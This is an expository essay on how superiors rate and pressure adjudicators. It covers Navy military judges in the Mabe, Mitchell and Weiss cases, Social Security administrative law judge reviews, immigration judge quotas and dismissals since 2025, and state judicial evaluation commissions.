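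Garvin judged the circuit by how many of its decisions went one way, on limited evidence. He read a report of every case but did not check the trial records to see that the cases were comparable. An officer who investigated the letter recalled Garvin saying that he knew too little about the cases to assess the circuit's findings or sentences. One month's figures can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges everywhere discharge one absentee in five and that a circuit sentences ten absentees a month. The circuit would have no discharges in about 11% of months, and at least one such month in roughly three years out of four, without being any more lenient than the rest. Garvin said that he wrote only when he saw a trend, not about isolated cases. He may have been right that there was a trend here, but he gave Henderson no comparison that would have shown it.

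Henderson received the letter on 30 June, showed it to the other judges in his circuit and reported it to the Judge Advocate General the next day. Before each trial he told the lawyers about it and invited them to question him, and he kept doing so until every lawyer in the circuit knew.

Petty Officer Mabe went on trial that August aboard the USS Forrestal in the Mediterranean. He had been absent for almost eight weeks and deliberately missed his ship's departure. His judge, Richard Noren, was a reservist on two weeks' duty. Noren had read Garvin's letter and told the defense so. Mabe's lawyer questioned him at length and did not challenge him. Mabe pleaded guilty, and Noren sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge, a reduction in rank and three months' confinement. A plea agreement suspended all but 30 days of the confinement.

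### Where the grumblings came from

Mabe appealed, arguing that Garvin had written the letter to raise sentences for Mabe's offense. The Navy and Marine Corps' appeal court, the Court of Military Review, took sworn evidence from everyone involved. Garvin testified that the phrase about grumblings was "poetic license" and mostly described his staff's reading of the case reports. He remembered a letter from an admiral, but could not find it and said it had not prompted the phrase. About a month later, Mabe's lawyers filed a letter dated 25 May 1988 in which the commander of US naval activities in the United Kingdom complained that Henderson had let a petty officer keep his rank after three months' absence. An admiral had forwarded the letter to Garvin with a supportive note.

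The judges concluded that Garvin had written to Henderson at least partly because of this complaint, and mainly to get heavier sentences. A commander's dissatisfaction had therefore reached a judge through the person who rated him. They held, by six votes to two, that this was unlawful command influence on every judge in the circuit and on Noren.

Having found this, they could uphold Mabe's sentence only if they were sure beyond reasonable doubt that the letter had not affected it. They were sure, noting that Mabe had pleaded guilty and, after hearing about the letter, had chosen to have Noren sentence him. Noren had also tried to talk him out of saying that he would prefer a bad-conduct discharge to any demotion. They found no evidence that sentences had become more severe in the circuit or in the Navy as a whole.

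This last finding is weaker than it may appear, because by the time of Mabe's trial everyone in the circuit was watching for the letter's effects, and Henderson had made it awkward for any judge to comply. If he had kept the letter to himself and begun to sentence a little more heavily, nobody outside the circuit would have known there was anything to investigate. *Mabe* is good evidence that a supervisor will use his position to pass on a complaint, but poor evidence of how often judges give way, since a case like this comes to light only when somebody speaks up.

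### Could a fitness report have said the same thing?

The two judges in the minority thought Garvin had been doing his job. Judge Freyer, who wrote for them, had been a circuit judge himself and used to add explanations to his case reports so that the chief judge would not misread an unusual sentence. He believed Garvin could have waited a few weeks and lawfully given Henderson a B or a C for judgement on his fitness report, with a paragraph explaining that Henderson's sentences were consistently below the norm. If so, a ban on the letter would protect nobody, because Garvin could put the same message on an official form and do more damage to Henderson's career.

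He had some support in the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute that governs courts-martial. At the time, Article 37 barred commanders from reprimanding a judge over a verdict or sentence. It also barred anyone subject to the Code from trying to coerce a court-martial or influence it by unauthorized means. A separate part of the article prohibited raters from considering, in a fitness report, how an officer had performed as a member of a court-martial, roughly the equivalent of a juror. That part also prohibited them from marking down a lawyer for zealously defending an accused person, but it did not mention judges.

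In Article 26(c), Congress barred the convening authority and its staff from preparing or reviewing any report on how the judge of a general court-martial, the most serious kind, performed on the bench. These judges answered to the Judge Advocate General or a delegate. Garvin was such a delegate, so Freyer concluded that Congress had trusted him to use his judgement. Freyer thought it would be absurd to evaluate judges without considering their main work. He imagined a judge with a vast overseas circuit who refused to believe any urine test and so could single-handedly wreck the Navy's campaign against drugs throughout the area.

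The Court of Military Appeals, a higher court made up of civilians, rejected this argument in 1991. It reasoned that military judges had no tenure and depended on fitness reports for their advancement and security, so letting the Judge Advocate General or his delegate grade their sentences would allow him to coerce them and to punish a judge for an honest mistake or an unpopular decision. A defendant's sentence could also depend on an unpublished policy, because the chief judge's views on severity would affect defendants who chose to be sentenced by a judge but not those who chose a panel of members. The court agreed with the lower court's majority that the letter had been unlawful influence and that it had not harmed Mabe.

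*Mabe* added a second protection for judges. Article 26 already barred the commander whose case was being tried from any role in the judge's fitness report, and the court ruled that whoever wrote the report could not consider the judge's verdicts or sentences. The events of 1988 suggest why the first protection was insufficient. Garvin was outside the commanders' chain of command and had no stake in any one trial, but he listened to the commanders and shared their view of what made a good sentence.

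### Who may criticize a judge

Judge Cox agreed that Mabe should lose but disagreed with nearly everything else in the majority's opinion. He had been a trial judge, and he saw the letter as a frank exchange between colleagues. He would have judged command influence by the speaker's intent, unless the listener had actually been influenced. He thought the judges in this circuit plainly had not been. Judges "are not above criticism", he wrote, and the real issue was who should deliver it.

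Cox wanted the chief judge to filter complaints about the courts, drop the unreasonable ones and tell a judge about the rest. Commanders and victims who are unhappy with the courts will complain to somebody, and Cox feared that if the law made it an offense to pass their complaints on, they would lose respect for the courts and look for ways around them. A commander might, for instance, deal with offenders without a trial. Cox was also thinking of judges who waste travel money, bully witnesses or schedule trials in glamorous ports. He trusted in choosing people of good character rather than in tenure or isolation.

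Cox was right that a judge who never hears complaints can go on being wrong. But his solution has the person who writes the judge's fitness report also pass on criticism, and a judge cannot easily tell advice from a warning when both come from the same superior. An earlier case, *United States v. Ledbetter* (1976), had suggested a way to separate the two jobs. An Air Force judge reported that senior lawyers had phoned him to ask him to explain his sentences. The Judge Advocate General had asked why he had not fined one defendant $50 "just for appearances sake". The Court of Military Appeals ruled that only an independent judicial commission could demand such explanations. Such a commission could still look into a judge who ignores all urine tests, but it would not decide whether the judge is promoted.

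Complaints about sentences were also one-sided, since they all came from commanders and their legal advisers who thought the sentences too light. A sailor who thinks his sentence too heavy can appeal, but he has no reason to write to the judge's rater. A rater who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about leniency, just as a company that re-examines only refusals will find only errors of excessive caution.

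### A new rater who consults the old one

The Judge Advocate General had acted long before the appeals were over. An official telephoned Henderson in the summer of 1988 to tell him what was planned. In September Henderson received a formal message with instructions to disregard everything in the letter about sentencing and to use his independent judgement. Garvin would no longer write his fitness reports. The Court of Military Appeals praised this as prompt action.

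According to a footnote by the Court of Military Review, the Judge Advocate General signed Henderson's next report himself, but first telephoned Garvin and obtained criticism of Henderson. The judges, who had seen the report, described it as mediocre at best. Garvin's comments did not concern Henderson's decisions in court. Freyer added that the Navy had extended Garvin's time as chief judge by a year.

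Henderson may have deserved a mediocre report. Garvin had a plausible complaint about money, since the circuit's travelling trials took about 30% of the judiciary's travel budget for less than 2% of its cases. But an outsider cannot tell whether the report fairly assessed Henderson's management or punished him for reporting his boss, and his colleagues could not tell either. They could see that the judge who exposed the letter had received a poor report while the letter's author had stayed on. An organization that replaces a compromised rater needs to stop the old rater from supplying the new one's opinions, even though the new rater will find this inconvenient because the old one usually knows the work best.

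### Transfers and fixed terms

A superior who is forbidden to mark down a judge for lenient sentences might move the judge to another job instead. At the lower court's hearing in *Mabe*, counsel conceded that a Judge Advocate General could lawfully do this to a judge whose sentences he disliked. Freyer hinted that this had happened. In *United States v. Graf* (1992), the Court of Military Appeals held that a Judge Advocate General could not transfer judges or withdraw their certification because of his opinion of their verdicts and sentences.

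But a transfer needs no stated reason, and officers change jobs routinely. A judge who suspects a penalty must prove what the superior was thinking. A fixed term avoids this difficulty because it prevents removal during the term for almost any reason, good or bad. Eugene Fidell, a military lawyer whose 1990 article called for a "path to judicial independence", was one of the lawyers who took this argument to the US Supreme Court. Their clients were two marines, Weiss and Hernandez, whom judges without fixed terms had convicted. The lawyers argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required military judges to have some fixed term, however short, but they did not ask for life tenure.

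The Supreme Court ruled against the marines in *Weiss v. United States* (1994). Chief Justice William Rehnquist explained that courts defer heavily to Congress on military matters, so the marines had to show that the reasons for fixed terms were "so extraordinarily weighty" as to override the balance Congress had chosen. But American courts-martial had operated for over 200 years without tenured judges, and for more than 150 of those years without any judge. A commission that Congress set up in 1983 had also considered guaranteed terms and advised against them. Rehnquist thought that existing safeguards were sufficient, citing Articles 26 and 37, *Mabe* and *Graf*. He noted that the marines had not claimed that their own judges were biased.

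The Supreme Court was deciding what the Constitution requires, and a system can meet that standard without being a good one. Rehnquist reasoned that judges were safe under the control of the Judge Advocates General because those officers had "no interest in the outcome of a particular court-martial". This fits badly with the facts of *Mabe*, in which Garvin had no such interest either but wanted heavier sentences across a whole circuit. The Navy's Judge Advocate General also works under the direction of the Secretary of the Navy and is responsible for a system that commanders rely on for discipline. He can lose his job too. In February 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force. Whatever Hegseth's reasons, judges who depend on such an officer for protection can lose it when he is dismissed.

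Congress has since moved part of the way towards fixed terms. The Military Justice Act of 2016 amended Article 26 to require that judges serve for minimum periods, with any exceptions the President's regulations may allow. In 2019 Congress revised Article 37 so that a defendant can overturn a verdict or sentence for a breach of that article only by showing material prejudice to his rights. This makes it harder for a defendant in Mabe's position to succeed, because the judges in Mabe's case assumed that the influence mattered unless they were sure it had not.

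A minimum term protects a judge from sudden removal, but a commander who hopes to become a captain will still come up for promotion and need another posting afterwards. To remove the incentive this creates, the Navy would have to make the bench an officer's last job or have someone outside the hierarchy decide on promotions. The civilians on the Court of Military Appeals had 15-year terms and no military rank to lose.

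### The appeal judges' own reports

The judges who had ruled on Garvin's letter also received fitness reports, and they soon had to rule on that practice. In *United States v. Mitchell*, a defendant who had pleaded guilty to theft and indecent assault argued that his appeal could not be fair because the Judge Advocate General graded the judges who would hear it. He had no evidence of pressure in his own case. The Court of Military Appeals' *United States v. Lewis* (1994) mentions more than 300 pending cases that raised the same point.

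According to Larson, the chief judge of the lower court, the Judge Advocate General signed the judges' fitness reports, but an assistant usually drafted them. The same assistant supervised the lawyers who argued appeals for the government and for defendants, and had to carry out the court's rulings across the Navy. A ruling that upset Navy policy could therefore create work for the person who would draft the judge's report. The system ranked the five Navy judges against one another and the three Marine judges in a group that included the assistant, so he was recommending marks for his own competitors.

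The Judge Advocate General could also influence a judge's career outside the fitness report. According to Reed, in *United States v. Mitchell*, holders of that office had sat on boards that chose officers for promotion and for involuntary early retirement. They also approved the next postings of Navy judges who left the court. If an appeal judge displeased the Judge Advocate General, the same officer might later help decide that judge's promotion, early retirement or next posting.

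One former judge, Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Rubens, believed that this had happened to him. He had taken part in several controversial decisions that set aside convictions, and then received mediocre reports and failed to make colonel. The officer who drafted the reports swore that he had not considered judicial decisions, and another senior lawyer also disputed Rubens's account. Larson and his colleagues declined to guess whether the decisions were the cause, since the setbacks had many other possible explanations. They were probably right not to find for Rubens on that evidence, but it is hard to see what better evidence a judge in his position could have offered. Freyer pointed out that a careful rater can make a report "virtually inscrutable". He had once written what he thought were superlative reports on an officer, and later learned from a member of the selection board that the board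 had marked them down because he had not underlined the key phrases. A rater could deliberately harm an officer by leaving out the underlining, and no appeal board would notice.

The court nevertheless upheld the reports, and so did the higher court. In *United States v. Mitchell*, Sullivan (1994) reasoned that *Mabe* and *Graf* already prohibited raters from considering verdicts and sentences, that courts should presume officials obey the law, and that nobody had shown otherwise. He sensed that the Navy's appeal judges were unhappy, but thought any reform had to come from Congress or the President. Congress had previously barred appeal judges from rating one another.

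Judge Wiss, who wrote separately from Sullivan, agreed that the conviction should stand but was less reassured. The majority had stressed that a judge under pressure could seek legal protection. Wiss replied that doing so takes courage, and that judges with enough courage to complain are likely to resist the pressure anyway, so the protection is least useful to the judges most likely to give in. He also observed that the appeal judges' work consisted of deciding cases. If raters could not consider those decisions, it was unclear, even to the judges themselves, what was being graded.

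Larson suggested some possible criteria, including industry, temperament, courtroom manner and adherence to rules of procedure and ethics. A rater can assess most of these without considering who won, and a lazy or abusive judge would score badly on them. But the form still required a mark for judgement, and a rater could hardly give one while ignoring all the judge's decisions. Three of the judges wanted the Navy to publish criteria written for judges and to bar anyone with an interest in their cases from rating them. Published criteria would give a judge with a poor report something definite to dispute, but they would not stop a hostile rater from marking a lenient judge down for temperament.

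## Agency judges, some never rated and some rated on output

The Navy had trouble grading its judges without grading their decisions. The US government has a simpler rule for civilian *administrative law judges*, whom nobody may grade. They hear disputes inside federal agencies, such as an appeal by someone whom the Social Security Administration has refused disability benefits, and they are employees of the agency whose decisions they review. Section 930.206 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Performance rating and awards*, bars an agency from rating an administrative law judge's job performance or giving the judge any award or incentive, whether money or an honor.

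Congress has protected these judges in other ways. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, sets their pay without regard to what their agency thinks of them. The employing agency must assign cases in rotation where it can, so that officials cannot steer a claim towards a judge they expect to refuse it. To dismiss a judge, the agency must show good cause at a hearing before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body that hears federal employees' appeals.

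Most people who judge cases for federal agencies lack some or all of these protections. Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026) counts more than 1,000 administrative law judges and about 10,000 other adjudicators. The other adjudicators include immigration judges, who decide whether the government may deport someone. The Department of Justice employs immigration judges, can rate them, and has dismissed more than 100 since January 2025.

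### Checking the judges who said yes

A claim for disability benefits goes first to a state agency. A claimant who loses there can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh and is the first official to meet the claimant in person. A claimant who loses again can appeal to the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council and then to a federal court, but an *allowance*, a decision to pay, normally ends the case because the winner has no reason to appeal. The Appeals Council could reopen an allowance on its own initiative, but by 1980 it had not done so for several years, so a judge could approve too many claims without anyone noticing the mistakes.

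In 1980 Congress was troubled that judges overturned so many state refusals and differed so much among themselves. It passed the Bellmon Amendment, which directed the agency to resume reviewing allowances. Louis Hays, who ran the hearings office, began in October 1981 with the 106 judges, about 13% of the total, who allowed at least 70% of claims. The Appeals Council was to review every allowance they made. The judges' association sued, and Judge Joyce Hens Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined the program in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984).

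Hays started with judges who had high allowance rates because his staff was limited and he thought it sensible to look where uncorrected errors were most likely. A study for Congress had found that the Appeals Council would have changed more of these judges' allowances than of other judges', and claimants were already bringing many denials to the Council themselves. But a high allowance rate is only a hint of error, since a judge may allow most claims because the local state agency refuses too many good ones. The agency's own lawyers told Hays that singling out these judges carried some legal risk and suggested reviewing some denials as well. A working group in his office had recommended the same in August 1980, but Hays decided against reviewing denials.

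In April 1982 the hearings office began instead to choose judges for review by their *own-motion rate*, which is how often the Appeals Council stepped in to correct their allowances. The rates came from a national random sample. Depending on the rate, the Council reviewed 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of a judge's allowances. To leave the program, a judge at first had to keep the rate down to 5% for three months in a row. Later, the rate only had to fall to about that of the national sample.

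A correction rate is closer to a measure of accuracy than an allowance rate is, but it measures how often the Appeals Council disagreed with a judge. The agency followed the Supreme Court but considered itself free to choose which lower-court decisions to adopt. The judges' job description, however, required them to take federal court decisions into account. A judge who followed a ruling that the agency had rejected could therefore be corrected for a decision that a federal court would have upheld.

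### The supervisor's own target

The judges suspected that Hays wanted fewer allowances, correct or not, because he stood to gain from a reduction. His performance plan listed lower allowance rates as one of its goals. He received a higher rating for fiscal year 1981, when allowance rates fell, than for 1982, when they did not. Hays replied that his goal was better decisions. Because errors were concentrated among the judges who allowed the most claims, he expected allowances to fall as accuracy improved.

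Two annual ratings are not enough to show what Hays's superiors were rewarding, but Green found more evidence in his office's papers. Hays had told the judges that their allowance rates were perceived as "untenable", and had passed on a fall in the rates as "good news". His staff referred to budget forecasts of allowance rates as "goals". Several progress reports on the program tracked the rates without mentioning quality. Green concluded that the office had an unstated aim of reducing allowances. Like the chief judge who wrote the letter in *Mabe*, Hays had nothing to gain from any single case, but he cared how many cases were decided each way.

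Hays never ordered anyone to refuse a claim, but in a memorandum of September 1982 he wrote that if a judge's performance did not improve after further review, the office would consider "other steps". The judges took this to mean charges before the Merit Systems Protection Board and possibly dismissal, though Hays denied having any such plan. One judge, Ainsworth Brown, testified that he felt compelled to practice "defensive adjudication" to protect himself and the record. In a close case, a judge who allowed the claim risked a correction, then a review of all their allowances, and perhaps a disciplinary case. Refusing the claim was much less risky, because the program did not review denials until the middle of 1983. Even after it began reviewing some, the office did not tell judges in general that it was doing so.

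Some of the judges did need correcting. The office in Fort Smith, Arkansas, was allowing about 90% of claims, far more than the office in Little Rock, which got its cases from the same state agency. Two Fort Smith judges, Jerry Thomasson and Francis Mayhue, suggested that the Appeals Council review all their decisions. The Council found serious faults. Mayhue had been relying on court cases older than some of the agency's regulations, and an official testified that Thomasson had said he did not read the regulations. Both judges went to headquarters for training in January 1982. The Council's deputy chairman said Mayhue's decisions improved markedly afterward. The two judges remembered hearing at the training that they would escape scrutiny only if they lowered their allowance rates to the national average. The trainer said he had merely answered a question about what the average was. Green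 believed that the officials were sincerely worried about the quality of Thomasson's work. But a judge whose every allowance was under review would have taken even an innocent answer about the average as advice.

### Judgment for the agency

Green ruled for the agency and dismissed the suit. She explained that administrative law judges have only a qualified independence. They find the facts for themselves, but they must follow the agency on law and policy, and the agency can reverse them. The exemption from performance appraisals does not stop the agency from recording how often it reverses each judge. Congress had also left open the possibility of dismissing a judge for bad work, and an agency would need to collect evidence to prove it.

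She nevertheless found that the "unremitting focus on allowance rates" had created an "untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". There was no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in to the pressure, but she thought, as a matter of common sense, that it might have changed some close cases, especially those that depended on subjective factors. Hays had testified that he never imagined the program could have this effect because he expected judges to resist any pressure, but Green wrote that he may have given them too much credit.

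She ordered no remedy because the agency had already made most of the changes the judges had asked for, so they lost the case. In June 1984 a new head of the hearings office had stopped selecting individual judges for review. The office would instead review a larger national random sample of allowances and a random sample of denials that nobody had appealed.

### Sampling both kinds of decision

Green considered the random sample fairer to judges, and it is also a better way to find errors. Suppose two judges each decide 500 claims, of which 300 clearly deserve payment, 100 clearly do not, and 100 are close. Half of the close claims deserve payment. Both judges decide all the clear claims correctly, but one allows every close claim and the other denies them all.

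| | Allows every close claim | Denies every close claim |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance rate | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong allowances | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong denials | 0 | 50 |
| Errors found per 100 allowances reviewed | 12.5 | 0 |
| Errors found per 100 decisions sampled at random | 10 | 10 |

Under the original Bellmon rules, the first judge would exceed the 70% threshold and have every allowance reviewed, while the second would not be reviewed, even though both make 50 mistakes. The first judge could leave the program by deciding cases as the second does, but would then wrongly deny benefits to 50 disabled people instead of wrongly granting them to 50 people who don't qualify. A judge could not avoid review this way if the agency sampled all decisions at random. Sampling works best if the agency reports wrong allowances and wrong denials separately, since the combined error rate of 10% does not show that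 the two judges err in opposite directions.

Hays pointed out that claimants' appeals are a partial check on denials. But some wrongly refused claimants are too ill, poor or discouraged to appeal, and the association presented evidence of significant problems among unappealed denials.

One-sided review also makes it hard to tell whether a program is working. When the agency ended the individual reviews, it said the selected judges' correction rates had moved closer to those in the national sample, which suggested that quality had improved. It may have, and Mayhue appears to be an example. But if a judge had started denying close claims, the Council would also have had fewer allowances to correct, so the figures for allowances would look much the same either way.

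Random sampling, a form of back-check, is slow to identify one bad judge. If a judge gets 10% of cases wrong, a sample of 100 decisions will typically include 4 to 16 errors, so a fairly good judge and a fairly poor one can easily look alike. Choosing judges for review by allowance rate concentrates effort where errors may be more common, as Hays argued. An agency can keep some of this advantage by using the random sample to decide whose work needs a closer look, then examining both that judge's allowances and denials.

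### The cost of leaving judges alone

Thirty years after the Bellmon reviews, the outcome of a Social Security claim still depended heavily on which judge heard it. *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017), by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the average judge allowed 67% of claims in fiscal year 2010, but one allowed 8.6% and another 99.7%. Individual judges disposed of anywhere from 1 to 3,620 cases that year, while the agency expected 500 to 700. Some of the lowest numbers probably belonged to new or part-time judges.

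Differences between claimants explain part of this variation, since some hearing offices serve older people or places with little available work. These differences matter less within one office, where judges mostly take cases in rotation. Yet in 2016, one judge's allowance rate was 22 percentage points above that of any other judge in the same office, and another's was 24 points below. The judges could not all have been applying the same standard, and nobody had rated them for it.

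By then the agency had its own monitoring system for finding problems. The system flags unusual combinations, such as a high allowance rate together with many decisions made without a hearing or frequent cases from the same lawyer. The agency then carries out a *focused review* of the judge's decisions to see whether they comply with its policies. It does not start a review because of an allowance rate alone. After two focused reviews and some training, one judge's allowance rate dropped from 96% to 76%. The Office of the Inspector General treated this as a move towards the average. Whether the judge's decisions also became more accurate would depend on which claims the judge had stopped allowing.

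Removal is slow when training fails. Two reviews of another judge found breaches of policy, and after each one the judge received training and returned to work. A third review in 2014 found more breaches. That May, the agency put the judge on paid leave and asked the Merit Systems Protection Board to approve a dismissal. The hearing took place almost three years later, in March 2017. The good-cause protection that makes it harder to punish an honest judge also contributes to such delays.

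David Daugherty, a judge in Huntington, West Virginia, decided 1,284 cases in fiscal year 2010 and allowed all but four. He took over the cases of a Kentucky lawyer, Eric Conn, told Conn what medical evidence to supply, and allowed the claims, sometimes without a hearing. Conn paid him more than $609,000 in cash for deciding about 3,149 cases between 2004 and 2011. Employees in the Huntington office had complained about Daugherty for years. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to taking illegal payments and was sentenced to four years in prison. The office's chief judge had already admitted conspiring to retaliate against one of the employees who informed on Daugherty.

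A rating based on output would have favored Daugherty, who cleared about twice as many cases as the agency expected. According to the inspector general, most judges with high allowance rates were also among the most productive in their offices. An allowance is usually quicker to write than a denial, which has to survive an appeal. The judges' association made this argument when it sued over the expectation of 500 to 700 decisions a year, which it said encouraged judges to allow claims. A federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the suit in 2015. The ban on ratings doesn't prevent the agency from routinely reading a judge's files or checking why one lawyer's cases keep reaching the same judge, either of which might have exposed Daugherty sooner.

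### Seven hundred cases a year

No such ban applies to immigration judges. In March 2018 the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts within the Justice Department, announced targets that took effect that October. For a satisfactory rating, a judge had to complete 700 cases a year and have fewer than 15% of decisions sent back by a higher body. With about 250 working days in a year, completing 700 cases leaves a little under three hours for each. Judges also had targets for finishing particular kinds of case on schedule.

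The targets did not openly favor either side. A judge could reach 700 as easily by granting asylum as by ordering deportations, as long as both took the same time. But a judge who postponed a hearing so that someone could find a lawyer or obtain documents from abroad would fall behind, and the person asking for the delay was usually the one facing deportation. The limit on returned decisions offered some protection against carelessness, but only when someone appealed. People without lawyers often don't appeal, and a hasty decision in such a case would count as a completion and never as an error. This is an example of the multitask problem, because the targets measured speed in every case but care only in cases that were appealed.

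The office withdrew the targets in October 2021, under President Biden. The targets seem to have troubled judges less than what came later. The New York Times' *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations* draws on interviews with more than two dozen judges who have served since January 2025. Many said officials had pushed them to work faster during Donald Trump's first term, but none had felt anything then like the pressure they felt now.

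### Dismissals since 2025

The Justice Department had about 750 immigration judges when Trump returned to office, and had dismissed more than 100 by April 2026. Before his return, it typically fired no more than a few a year. The Biden administration dismissed at least six Trump appointees in 2022, and Republicans protested. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* cites a Congressional Research Service count of more than 200 judges who were fired or resigned in 2025 and the first three months of 2026.

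The first judges dismissed were mostly in their two-year trial period, when any federal agency can dismiss employees easily. In July 2025 the department began dismissing established judges too, arguing that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, lets it remove them without giving a cause. The National Association of Immigration Judges (2026), the judges' union, told a federal appeals court that almost 40 established judges had been dismissed this way. The union believes officials chose them because they ruled against the government too often.

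A good deal of evidence suggests that the Justice Department chose which judges to fire by how often they granted asylum, although it has not explained how it chose. During Trump's second term, the fired judges granted asylum to 46% of applicants before their dismissal, while the judges who kept their jobs granted it to 15%. About eight judges lost their jobs in New York in one round in December 2025. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* found that they had granted asylum or some other relief 85.5% of the time on average. Two government employees told the Times anonymously that officials in the White House and the Justice Department were studying judges' grant rates. In April 2026 the White House announced that the president had replaced "activist judges" who granted asylum at a "sky-high rate". The union's brief dates this announcement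 a year too early and traces the dismissals to it. Most of the dismissals came before the announcement, so it is an explanation after the fact, though a very frank one.

In a department memorandum of August 2025, the director of the courts wrote that "statistically improbable outcome metrics" might indicate bias or a failure to follow the law, and might call for action against a judge. The memorandum allows for sample size and the type of cases a judge hears. The second allowance is essential because, according to the union, asylum claims succeed 62% of the time for applicants from China and 5% of the time for those from Mexico. A judge who decides exactly as everyone else does will therefore grant about 51% of claims if four-fifths of the applicants are Chinese and the rest Mexican, and about 16% if the proportions are reversed. The union says that the department made no visible allowance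 for such differences when it chose whom to dismiss. The department also treated the two extremes differently, since almost no judges who refused most claims lost their jobs.

Officials also examined decisions to grant bond more closely than refusals. One judge told the Times that judges had to inform a supervisor whenever they released someone on bond. Three people said that the chief immigration judge's office had sometimes emailed judges to ask why they had done so, but no one described having to explain a refusal.

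A formal rating seems to have offered little protection. Clarence Wagner, a judge for 16 years, most of them in Hawaii, was dismissed by a three-sentence email in May 2026. News From The States reports his account that an evaluation less than a month earlier had been entirely positive. He could not produce it because the department had locked him out of his computer. If he is right, he was dismissed for reasons his evaluation did not cover, and other judges will learn much more from his dismissal than from his evaluation.

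The administration says it is repairing a broken system. The courts had a backlog of more than 3 million cases, and people with weak claims could live and work in the country for years while they waited. In 2025 the backlog fell for the first time in at least two decades. *DOJ targets slow immigration judges as Trump pushes faster deportations* (Santana, 2026) reports that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, described the judges he wanted to remove as working too slowly or not following the law. Both would be legitimate complaints about a judge, and a department with evidence of them could present it at a hearing.

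### Evidence that judges decided differently

Judges granted fewer than 10% of asylum claims in early 2026, the lowest rate in the Times's data. Replacing generous judges with strict ones would lower the rate even if no judge started ruling differently. As a rough calculation, if 100 judges granting 46% of claims and 650 granting 15% each heard the same number of cases, the overall rate would be about 19%. Removing the 100 would lower it to 15%. The administration's new judges granted about 6%, so adding the 143 it had announced would lower the overall rate further, to roughly 13%.

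The actual rate was lower than that. New judges could account for the whole difference only if they had decided more than half of all cases, which is hardly possible when many had only just started. The judges who stayed must therefore have been granting fewer claims by early 2026 than they had on average since Trump's return. Jem Sponzo and Kyle Dandelet, two New York judges whom the department dismissed in May 2026, had granted asylum far more often than the national average. *Trump Administration Fires Two More New York City Immigration Judges* (Taft, 2026) reported that even their denial rates had risen after the 2024 election.

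Fear of dismissal is one explanation. The cases may also have changed, but the Times found that the fall persisted after it adjusted for applicants' nationality, date of arrival and whether they were in detention. Or superiors may have changed the rules, which judges have to follow whether they are afraid or not. The department told judges, for instance, to stop holding bond hearings for nearly everyone who had entered illegally. Court statistics cannot show whether a judge was following a new rule or was afraid of being fired, and the judge may not know either. The judges' own accounts suggest that fear played at least some part, but those who agreed to talk to a reporter may have felt it more than most.

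### From a $12 fee to a lost job

Courts have long dealt with this uncertainty by asking whether a judge had a reason to lean one way instead of whether the judge did. In *Tumey v. Ohio*, decided in the 1920s, the official who tried a defendant received $12 for a conviction and nothing otherwise. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. It accepted that some officials would ignore the $12, but held that a trial is unfair if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". The National Association of Immigration Judges calculates that $12 then is worth $229 now, and points out that an immigration judge risks an entire salary.

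A financial stake other than a fee can also disqualify a judge. In 1973 the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a board of optometrists in private practice, who were deciding whether to suspend competitors employed by a chain of shops. If the chain closed, its customers might come to the board members. But the benefit must be reasonably likely. In 1980 the Court allowed a Labor Department official to impose fines for child labor, even though the money could in theory have gone to his regional office, because the department had never distributed fines that way.

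Judges at the US Patent and Trademark Office can earn bonuses that depend partly on how many decisions they write. They decide whether to open a review of a disputed patent and, if they do, usually conduct the review themselves. A patent owner argued that this gave them a financial reason to open reviews, since each one gave them more decisions to write. In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this argument, partly because the judges had a large backlog of other appeals and could earn credit toward their bonuses from those instead. That reasoning is persuasive while the backlog lasts, but if it cleared, the judges could get more work by opening reviews. An employer that pays reviewers by volume should check whether one answer creates more work that counts toward their pay than the other.

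The union filed its brief in an appeal about the removal of judges, and the outcome may affect judges whom nobody is allowed to rate. Early in 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that the president's constitutional powers allowed the Justice Department to fire two supervising immigration judges at will. The board reasoned that these judges make policy, and that their decisions become final decisions of the United States if nobody appeals. It confined the ruling to immigration judges, but a lawyer who handles such cases told Bloomberg Government that it would apply to all administrative law judges. If it does, an agency that is forbidden to rate a judge could still fire that judge for allowing too many disability claims.

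The best argument for the board's position is that voters elect a president to carry out a policy, and an official whom nobody can remove may obstruct it. But Green's opinion describes how an agency can insist on its policy without threatening anyone's job. It can write a regulation that binds every judge, or reverse a decision on appeal and give reasons. Anyone who objects can then challenge the regulation or the reversal in court, whereas a three-sentence dismissal gives them nothing to challenge.

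The ban on rating administrative law judges has so far survived. In April 2026 the Office of Personnel Management withdrew a 2020 proposal to rewrite the rules on hiring and managing these judges. According to Govly, it did so because the public comments were out of date and agencies had already carried out the underlying presidential order. PolicyRisk's *OPM Backs Off 2020 Judge Hiring Rule Shake-Up* (2026) notes that the office promised new rules later in the year, and lists a proposal on appointing the judges that was open for comment until 17 November 2026. New appointment rules would not necessarily affect the rating ban. Even if the office repealed the ban, a statute would still exempt the judges from the ordinary staff appraisal system.

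### Surveys and commissions

Several American states rate their judges without counting how they rule. In Utah and Colorado, voters decide periodically whether a judge should stay in office, and a commission of lawyers and other citizens advises them. The commission sends questionnaires asking lawyers who have appeared before the judge, and others such as jurors and court staff, to score the judge on qualities such as knowledge of the law, fairness to both sides, clarity and punctuality. Utah also sends trained volunteers to sit in court and note whether the judge listens and explains what is happening. Colorado's commissioners read a selection of the judge's written decisions.

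This partly answers the question the Navy's appeal judges asked about what a rater could assess if not their decisions. People who lost a case can still say whether the judge had read the papers and let them speak. The commission is also separate from any department that wants more convictions or fewer benefit payments, and it publishes its criteria.

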